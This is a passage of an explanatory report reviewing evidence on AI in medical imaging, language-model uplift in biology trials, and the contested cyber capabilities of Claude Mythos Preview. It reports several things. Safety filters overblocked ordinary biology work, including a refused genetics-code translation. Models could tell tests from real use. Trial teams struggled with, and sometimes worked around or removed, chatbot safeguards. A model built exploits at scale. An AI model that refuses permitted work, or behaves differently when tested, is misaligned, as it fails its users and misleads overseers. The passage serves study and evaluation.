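The accuracy of these programs can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals that did not supply the training data. Hospitals use different machines and settings, and a network may learn to rely on details that have nothing to do with disease. For example, if one hospital scanned its sickest patients on a portable machine, the network could learn to recognise the machine. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks in the image.

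Training sets also tend to underrepresent children, women and people from ethnic minorities, and developers often leave out blurred scans and uncertain diagnoses. Tests are therefore easier than clinical work. In a 2022 study, a pneumonia detector did badly when the disease was mild or when another lung condition resembled it.

Testing at many hospitals would reveal some of these problems, but developers often don't do it. Of the programs authorised in the United States in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested at only one hospital.

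### How a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

A detector of machine-written text gives mostly false alarms when few posts are machine-written, as the GPT-2 case showed. A medical program has the same problem where a disease is rare, even if its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears) are the same everywhere. A doctor therefore can't tell from those two figures alone how likely a flagged patient is to be ill.

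In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists working with AI achieved a sensitivity of about 80% and a specificity of about 98.5%, as Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). Of 10,000 women who come for screening, about 80 have a cancer that will show up then or within two years. At the trial's rates, radiologists would flag 64 of these women and miss 16. They would also wrongly flag 1.5% of the other 9,920 women, or 149. Of the 213 women flagged, 70% would not have cancer.

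| Group of 10,000 people | With the disease | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, half of them ill | 5,000 | 4,000 | 75 | 98% |
| Patients with symptoms, a tenth ill | 1,000 | 800 | 135 | 86% |
| Breast screening | 80 | 64 | 149 | 30% |
| Disease ten times rarer | 8 | 6 | 150 | 4% |

The detector is the same in every row. A developer who tested it on the first group would see hardly any false alarms, but a hospital that then used it for screening would find that most of its alarms were false. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would also miss more cancers.

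The problem grows when a hospital runs many single-purpose programs on each scan. If 20 programs each raised a false alarm for about 1.5% of healthy patients, and their errors were independent, about 26% of healthy patients would get at least one false alarm. Somebody has to check each alarm. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford University's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that this is why detection software can slow radiologists down.

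### The first mammography software

American doctors had already tried using software to help read mammograms on a large scale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved the first such software in 1998, after trials in which doctors did better with it. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began paying for this kind of software in 2001. By 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms.

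Mousa describes how poorly the software worked in ordinary clinics. Researchers analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted it. Those seven carried out 20% more biopsies (taking tissue to test for cancer) but found no more cancer than before. Medicare stopped paying extra for its use in 2018.

One reason was that doctors trusted the software too much. In a 2004 experiment, 20 specialists read mammograms with the software's marks, and a second group read the same mammograms without them. The first group found barely half of the cancers, while the second found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark, apparently because doctors took the absence of a mark as a sign that the breast was healthy. A 2011 review found that clinicians who received wrong computer advice were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than those who received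 none.

Doctors can also trust software too little. When seven alarms in ten are false, a busy radiologist who dismisses one will usually be right, but will occasionally miss a cancer. Telling doctors to be more sceptical would therefore replace one kind of error with another.

### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial is the strongest evidence that newer software does better. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard there. In the other group, AI first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with higher scores, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. About 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast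 screening*.

| Result | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports that radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading.

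The main question was whether screening with AI would miss more cancers that then appeared before the next screening. Gommers and colleagues decided in advance to accept a rate of such cancers up to 20% higher than in the comparison group. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI therefore stayed within the limit, fairly narrowly, but the result doesn't prove that it reduces these cancers.

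AI helped find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. This suggests that most of the extra cancers would not have been noticed in that time. Finding them sooner may save lives, but some may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. These results do not show which is the case, because they cover detection rather than deaths.

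Results from other countries mostly agree. In Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, using AI raised cancer detection by 13.8%. Denmark's programme found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, up from 7.0, and had fewer false positives. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. The Danish and German figures are weaker evidence because nobody randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI.

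The difference from the 1990s comes partly from better software and partly from how it is used. The older software mainly added marks for doctors to check, whereas in MASAI, AI was also used to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) stresses that the gains depend on the particular tool and on how a programme uses it, so a hospital cannot assume that any mammography AI it buys will match MASAI's results.

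### Use, staffing and pay

The FDA had authorised 1,430 AI-enabled medical devices by the end of 2025, including 331 that year (Lee and Youn, 2026, *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*). It authorised about two a year from 1995 to 2015. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. These figures overstate the number of different products, because a new version of an old device can be counted again. Lee and Youn also warn that authorisation does not mean a device has been adopted.

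In Britain, 75% of radiology departments were using AI in 2025, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which had replies from every department. More than half used it to help interpret images. Of these, nearly three quarters said it had made no difference to their workload, 13% said it had reduced it, and 15% said it had increased it. One radiologist said AI slowed stroke reporting because it was often wrong and the report then had to explain why. Some departments had only just installed their software, so the benefits may still come.

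American figures are less certain. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* describes a survey of 215 breast-imaging specialists, about 47% of whom said they had adopted AI for detecting cancer.

American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 that year, the third-highest of any specialty in the survey reported by AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses more than 250 AI models, has 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016.

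Radiologists' high pay partly reflects scarcity. The number of practising American radiologists rose by about 12% from 2010 to 2022, barely faster than the population, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. In Britain the number of complex scans has grown by 5.9% a year since 2020 and the number of consultant radiologists by 3.9%, leaving the country with about 32% fewer consultants than it needs. These figures show that AI has not replaced radiologists, but not that it created the extra demand, which has other causes, such as an ageing population and medical guidelines that call for more scans.

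### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Regulators treat software that helps a doctor differently from software that works alone. According to Mousa, the maker of an assistive program only has to show the FDA that it performs as well as one already on the market. A program that works alone must also detect and reject scans it cannot handle. IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage caused by diabetes, is one of the few to qualify. It accepts only adults not already diagnosed with such damage, and if a photograph is too poor, it stops and refers the patient to a specialist.

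Retraining a program has usually meant applying for approval again, which keeps hospitals behind the best available technology. In 2024 the FDA introduced a procedure meant to make updates easier, but Lee and Youn note that nobody has yet measured its effect.

Liability is a separate obstacle, because a faulty program can harm many patients before anyone notices. Some American malpractice insurers cover only diagnoses that a doctor has reviewed, and one sells policies with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR addresses this by promising to compensate clinics for the program's mistakes if they follow its instructions.

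Hospitals also need someone to pay for the software. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) describes a company report concluding that insurance payments determine which imaging AI comes into wide use. The older mammography software, for example, spread across the country while Medicare paid extra for it, although it was not finding more cancer.

The largest obstacle may be that radiologists do much more than read scans. British consultants spend 48% of their time reporting on scans and the rest on work such as advising other doctors, attending meetings about patients, and teaching. If AI halved the time they spend on reports and saved no other time, the 68 consultants Britain has for every 100 it needs could do the work of about 89, which would still leave a shortage. This calculation applies less well to radiologists who work from home reading scans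 all day, whom AI could replace more easily.

Faster reading may also lead doctors to order more scans. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, its radiologists' productivity rose 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. In the United States, scans per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008.

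Some hospital managers think these obstacles are now mostly regulatory. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this. Some evidence supports Katz's claim for routine mammograms. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists did, close enough to meet the trial's standard. But the trial covered one type of scan in a screening programme, so it provides little evidence about how well AI would read a CT scan of an injured patient, who might have any of many different problems.

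### AI that diagnoses and prescribes

Generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, could take on medical tasks that image-reading software leaves to doctors, such as questioning a patient and deciding what is wrong. In a discussion paper, the FDA has asked how it should evaluate medical devices that use generative AI before they go on sale and how it should monitor them afterwards.

Simulated cases are a cheap way to test such a system before it treats anyone. The system asks questions, orders tests and receives prepared answers. But a simulated case leaves out much of the work. No one has to examine the patient, notice that he is getting worse, work out that he has forgotten to mention a medicine, wait for a scanner, or explain the result to a frightened family. Published cases also have a diagnosis worth finding, whereas most people with a headache do not have a rare disease. A system that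 does very well on published cases could still send too many healthy people for tests, for the same reason that screening produces false alarms. A trial with real patients, like MASAI, would show whether it does.

Once such a system is in use, doctors could check its early decisions closely and later ones less often. If an AI prescribes acne creams, a doctor who reviews its first 500 prescriptions would catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If the first 100 contained no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 without one it could be as high as 0.6%. That is probably acceptable for an acne cream, but doctors would need to check far more cases from a program that reads scans for cancer before they could safely stop.

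## Help with biology from language models

A language model that can explain laboratory work to a student could also explain it to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Few people have ever had the skills to make one, and some people fear that chatbots will give those skills to people with no training. Models now outscore specialists on written questions about such work. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the main tasks than novices without it.

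### Who raised the fear, and how companies responded

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) cites warnings from 2022 and 2023, including one from the White House. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024), a Nature article co-written by two researchers at RAND, an American think tank, urged governments to work out quickly which risks deserved most attention and how to test for them. AI companies also warned about their own products. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI's executives expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach the high-risk class in its safety rules.

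OpenAI distinguishes two dangers: AI could give more people access to what experts already know, or it could help create something new. Anthropic has a threshold for each danger, meaning a level of capability that calls for stricter safeguards. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. To reach the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, a model would have to perform like a world-leading expert or a top research team.

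Anthropic first switched on its stricter safeguards in 2025, with Claude Opus 4. It called this a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out that risk is much weaker evidence of danger than showing that the model could give such help.

Governments have also begun paying for research. In autumn 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and prevent misuse.

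### The trials of early 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND trial in which teams planned a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Each team had up to seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours. The plans made with AI were not significantly more workable than the others, according to the findings quoted in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism* (2024).

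Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a team that RAND added partway through its study because other teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safeguards. The added team's members had a lot of experience with language models, and it scored almost twice as high on average as the comparable teams. RAND concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a language model. When teams differ that much, a modest effect of AI is hard to detect.

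OpenAI's trial, published the same month, had 100 participants: 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Everyone did five written tasks, and experts who didn't know who had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and the difference in the other group was 0.25 points, but neither difference was statistically significant.

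OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. The biologists used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version, so the biologists' larger gain may have come from the lack of refusals. Participants found relevant published material more easily than OpenAI had expected, so a chatbot could add less.

### Written questions on which models beat specialists

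By 2025 models did much better on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems that arise in laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model on that test outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 48.3% to 61% for 13 models on the similar Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 31% for human experts.

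Strict marking helps explain the low expert score of 31%. Each question presents several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the true ones. If a question has five statements and someone judges each correctly 79% of the time, independently of the others, they get the whole question right about 31% of the time (0.79⁵). A score of 61% would require about 91% accuracy on each statement. In this example, the models still lead, but by about 12 percentage points per statement, compared with 30 points in the headline scores.

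Zhang and colleagues also tested whether novices could use this knowledge. Ten people without a scientific background worked on written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had studied science and could program, did longer tasks on a computer. Overall, people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

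The AI models working alone often did even better than the novices using them. Novices sometimes failed to get a good answer that the model could have given, or got one and did not use it. Safeguards were apparently not the main difficulty, since about 90% of participants reported little trouble getting the information they wanted.

### Anthropic's own trials

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4. Participants, in groups of 8 to 10, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans.

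Zhang and colleagues describe the gain from using Claude as notable, and it contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply the stricter safeguards. The company also relied on expert testing and knowledge questions, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025), the long report that a developer publishes about a new model. But a few unusually able people could change the result in groups this small, and a plan on paper may not work in a laboratory.

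In a later trial with Claude Mythos Preview, no participant wrote a plan that graders considered both greatly improved by the model and realistic enough to carry out. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the model's system card, reports that the model favored complicated approaches over practical ones and had trouble telling which plans were feasible. These weaknesses are serious for novices, who cannot easily spot a bad plan themselves.

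### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

When Los Alamos National Laboratory began working with OpenAI on biological risks, it pointed out that OpenAI's earlier experiments had measured only written work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested people in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

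Participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled parts of producing a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed a core set of three tasks. Four people in the AI group did, compared with five in the other group. Both the researchers and a panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters had expected far more people to succeed, and the AI group to do clearly better.

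| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Panel's forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Four of the 77 people succeeded, so the true completion rate for such novices is unlikely to be above about 13%. The panel's 27% was therefore too high for these models, at least within eight weeks. The ratio of the groups' success rates is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about 2.6. Both predicted ratios fall inside that range. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

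The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it cannot rule out that they doubled the small number who succeed. Under Murray and colleagues' formula, doubling that number would double expected harm if nothing else changed.

Other results from the trial favour AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group's successes came about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. They pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they chose in advance.

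### Why the laboratory result differs from the written tests

Zhang's and Hong's trials used many of the same models, so weaker AI is unlikely to explain the smaller effect in the laboratory. A more likely reason is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill. A novice who has read that cells must stay free of contamination may still contaminate them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos demonstrate the physical technique.

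Novices in the laboratory also had to decide what to ask and judge the answers. On one core task, the models frequently got technical details wrong, and the AI group requested the right materials about as often as the internet group.

Practice with AI might help, though the evidence is mixed. RAND's experienced users did well, but in Hong's trial heavier users were no more successful at growing cells than lighter users. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between the second and eighth weeks, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

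The participants' work was easier than a real attacker's because they did not have to find materials, equip a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But a real attacker might have a trained partner or more time than the eight weeks the participants had.

Developers have released several generations of models since the trial ended in August 2025. Hong and colleagues published it the following February, and they warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer tools make fewer errors in this kind of work and people are getting better at using AI. Hands-on skill may remain an obstacle for longer than missing knowledge, but automated laboratory equipment could reduce that obstacle too. A new trial of the same length would face the same delay, so such results will usually describe models that developers have already replaced.

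### Anthropic's thresholds in late 2026

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached its lower threshold, which covers weapons that are not novel. It did the same for Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's September 2026 system card. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. In June, it had found this harder to judge for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

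Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of system cards, agreed with the November judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. His doubt is well founded. According to *Section 2* of the online summary quoted above, Mythos Preview had already reached the top of many of Anthropic's tests, so the company's conclusion rested partly on judgement. Once a model gets nearly everything right, the same test cannot show how much better its successor is. Trials with people can still measure the improvement, but they take months.

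Models can also tell a test from real use. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that this earlier model often could, and he agrees with the company that this was not yet distorting the results much.

The harm recorded so far is a poor guide to the risk of a rare disaster. If AI had raised the yearly chance of a biological attack to 5%, there would still be an 86% chance of three years passing without one. Three years without an attack therefore would not show whether the risk is negligible or higher than most governments would tolerate.

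### The cost of the safeguards

Anthropic releases its strongest models in two forms. The public form, Fable, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that some other companies limit public access to AI agents that can operate biological software.

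These safeguards also stop legitimate work. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes asking Fable to help translate a widely used genetics program into another programming language. The filter rejected the request at once and offered to send it to a weaker model, which had helped with similar conversions before. In November Turner (2026), in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, was impressed by the latest version but warned that anyone doing real biology with it would probably run into its safeguards.

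An anonymous biologist argues in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological danger while publishing little evidence that its models are good at biology. The biologist fears that these claims will bring heavy regulation and delay new treatments. The complaint about evidence is partly fair, because outsiders cannot check a trial whose tasks are secret. But publishing those tasks could help an attacker, so some secrecy is justified.

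Mowshowitz also found the range of blocked biology questions comically broad. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he estimated that Fable's filters, including those for hacking and AI development, stopped about 5% of ordinary requests. He still defended the filters because, without them, Anthropic would have given the public only the weaker model. That argument is weaker for biologists, whose requests may fall mostly within the blocked 5%.

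### What biologists use language models for

Most biologists who use language models want help with much more ordinary work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints, papers posted before peer review, acknowledged using a language model. Almost as many preprints mentioned language models as mentioned specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins (Abrishami, *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*). The uses include reading the literature, writing and coding (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

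Actual use is probably far higher, because many authors do not mention it. Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, looked for words that became unusually common after chatbots appeared. By the end of 2025, 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed an excess of such words. In a study of 75,000 papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed the use of AI writing tools, according to *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026). The figures cover different papers and kinds of use, so the gaps between them do not measure concealment exactly.

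This is a large change from October 2024. Ithaka S+R found then that over 60% of biomedical researchers had tried generative AI in their research, but most used it sparingly or had stopped, and many doubted its accuracy.

AI has made much less difference at the laboratory bench. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1% saw it delivering value in hands-on laboratory work.

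## Claude Mythos Preview: what was claimed and what tests showed

The evidence about AI hacking is more direct than the evidence about biology, because researchers can safely attack a copy of a web browser but cannot safely try out a biological weapon. Experts still disagreed sharply when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Some saw a turning point for computer security, and others saw a marketing stunt.

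### The announcement and Project Glasswing

Anthropic wrote that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected similar models to spread soon, and warned that the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It hoped to offer models of this class to the public once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

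The partners that got early access through Project Glasswing included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also promised a public report within 90 days.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), describes how Anthropic's researchers searched for security flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a flaw, and left it to read and experiment. Many copies of the model worked at once, each on a different file, and another copy checked the reports. One flaw was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting a problem.

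Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Developers had repaired less than 1% of the flaws, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published digital fingerprints of some reports, so that anyone could later confirm the reports had existed at the time.

The figure of "thousands" was also partly an estimate. Human reviewers had examined 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The estimate relies on the remaining reports being as accurate. But Anthropic sent the most severe reports to reviewers first, so the 198 may not be typical.

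### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a security tester's review of the dispute, compares finding a flaw to noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, and building an exploit to making a pick that opens it. An attacker needs both. Software maintainers mainly need to find the flaw, because a repair works whether or not anyone has built an exploit. An exploit still helps them by proving that the flaw is real and showing how urgent the repair is.

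Exploits are much harder to build than the padlock comparison suggests, because modern software has several layers of defence. A flaw that breaches one layer is often useless until an attacker combines it with other flaws.

The largest gain Anthropic measured in Mythos Preview was in building exploits. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but could rarely exploit them. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 4.6 built two working exploits and Mythos Preview built 181. In another test, researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The model picked out 40 that looked usable and built working exploits for more than half of them. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked it for exploits in the evening and had a finished one the next morning.

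Carlini and colleagues also reported failures. In several thousand scans of Linux, the model found flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but the system's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them. The Linux exploits it did build were for an attacker who already had an ordinary account on the machine. The OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash a machine but not take it over, and the researchers thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit.

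### Whether cheap models could find the same flaws

AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws, raised the most widely quoted objection. Its founder, Fort, gave eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, the code containing two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight recognised the flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. That flaw was 17 years old and let an outsider take complete control of some servers. Only one of the eight fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and another declared the same code secure. Fort concludes that the system that directs a model to the right code and checks its answers matters most, and that many models could do the rest.

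But AISLE's models had a great deal of help. They received the single relevant function (a short section of a program) and an explanation of how the rest of the program used it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that the OpenBSD prompt even hinted at the calculation that went wrong.

After Fort published the results, a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. A model that reports a flaw in both the faulty and the repaired code has not really found it. AISLE then repeated the test three times on each of six models. Five raised at least one false alarm, and three did so every time.

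Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave models less help. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it tested five models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It told them only which file to search and gave each model eight tries at each flaw. None of the 80 tries produced a fully correct answer. GPT-5.4 did best on the FreeBSD flaw, with two partly correct answers out of eight. When Semgrep narrowed the search to the function containing the FreeBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 recognised it every time.

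Semgrep did not run Mythos Preview on the same files, however, and eight tries are not many. Anthropic made about a thousand runs over OpenBSD's code to find the flaw it showcased. A model that finds a flaw in one try out of ten has a 43% chance of missing it in all eight tries. People can afford to run a cheap model far more than eight times.

AISLE's follow-up test gave cheap models whole files instead of a hand-picked function. Fort's *System Over Model* describes the simple scanner used, which combined instructions written for common kinds of flaw with several rounds of checking. Six models each scanned the file containing the FreeBSD flaw three times. They found the flaw in 13 of the 18 runs, and raised only one false alarm in 18 runs on the repaired version. GPT-5.4 found it all three times, so the better instructions and the checking probably explain much of the difference from Semgrep's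 result.

The scanner also went through about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code. Hundreds of suspected flaws passed its own checks, and AISLE examined the 30 to 40 most promising more closely. Several were real, unfixed bugs. The computing for the whole project cost less than $100, not counting the time people spent on the review.

Fort does not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way. No model built a working exploit in either study, although the models in the first study described how one might work. AISLE therefore has good evidence that cheap models can find some of the flaws Anthropic presented as remarkable, but hardly any evidence about building exploits, the ability that had improved most.

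### The comparison with GPT-5.5

OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on many security benchmarks, and releasing GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe. Sceptics therefore argued that Mythos Preview could hardly be much more dangerous.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives two reasons why the models looked so similar. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received in April. Both models also scored near the maximum on several benchmarks, which left little room for a difference to appear.

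Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, a harder test of exploit building. The test uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. To reach the highest level, a model must get the browser to run any code the attacker chooses, though still inside a protected area. Mythos Preview reached that level for 16 to 18 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 for one or two, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*.

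The difference in finding flaws was much smaller. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that XBOW, a security company that tested Mythos Preview, found that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. On the same test, Mythos Preview found about 11 flaws for each one it missed and GPT-5.5 found about 7.5, which means they found roughly 92% and 88% of the flaws.

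XBOW also found Mythos Preview weaker at tasks that required judgement, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run. Giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money, so a company with a fixed security budget might sensibly have chosen GPT-5.5 even with access to both.

### One flaw in cURL, hundreds in Firefox

cURL is a program for transferring data, with over 20 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, expected a long list of flaws when someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned its 178,000 lines of code. The scan reported five "confirmed" security flaws. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg explains that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug, which left a single flaw of low severity. The scan also turned up about twenty bugs that did not affect security,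 nearly all of them real. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg called the hype about Mythos "primarily marketing".

AISLE reports that cURL has confirmed 12 more flaws since the scan. Unless those were all in newer code, the scan missed some. The usual reply, that cURL's developers had already checked their code so thoroughly that little was left to find, is therefore only partly convincing. But this was a single scan, and Stenberg could not rerun it or try different instructions, so it may not show the best the model could do.

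By contrast, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla credits Mythos Preview with 271 of them, all fixed in one release, and with about a third of another 111. Together that is roughly 308, almost three quarters of the total. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that an action as ordinary as visiting a web page could trigger them.

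Mozilla partly credits its own software, which ran the model on many files at once, tested each suspected flaw and removed duplicates. It had already used this software with Opus 4.6, and monthly fixes had risen to 60–70 in February and March. Mozilla does not report comparing the two models on the same code with the same effort, so it is unclear how many of the 271 bugs Opus 4.6 would eventually have found.

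An attacker would generally need to combine several bugs like these 271 to break into a computer. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if someone might be able to exploit it with enough effort, and it usually does not build an exploit to check. In Mozilla's logs, the model often tried one route out of the browser's protected area and failed because an earlier design change had closed it.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Stenberg thinks that any project not yet scanned with modern AI tools will probably find a huge number of flaws, whichever model it uses. cURL had been through several such scans by May, while Mozilla had been running its AI system for only a few months on Firefox, a much more complicated program. A large part of Firefox's total may therefore have come from searching thoroughly for the first time.

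### A simulated attack on a company network

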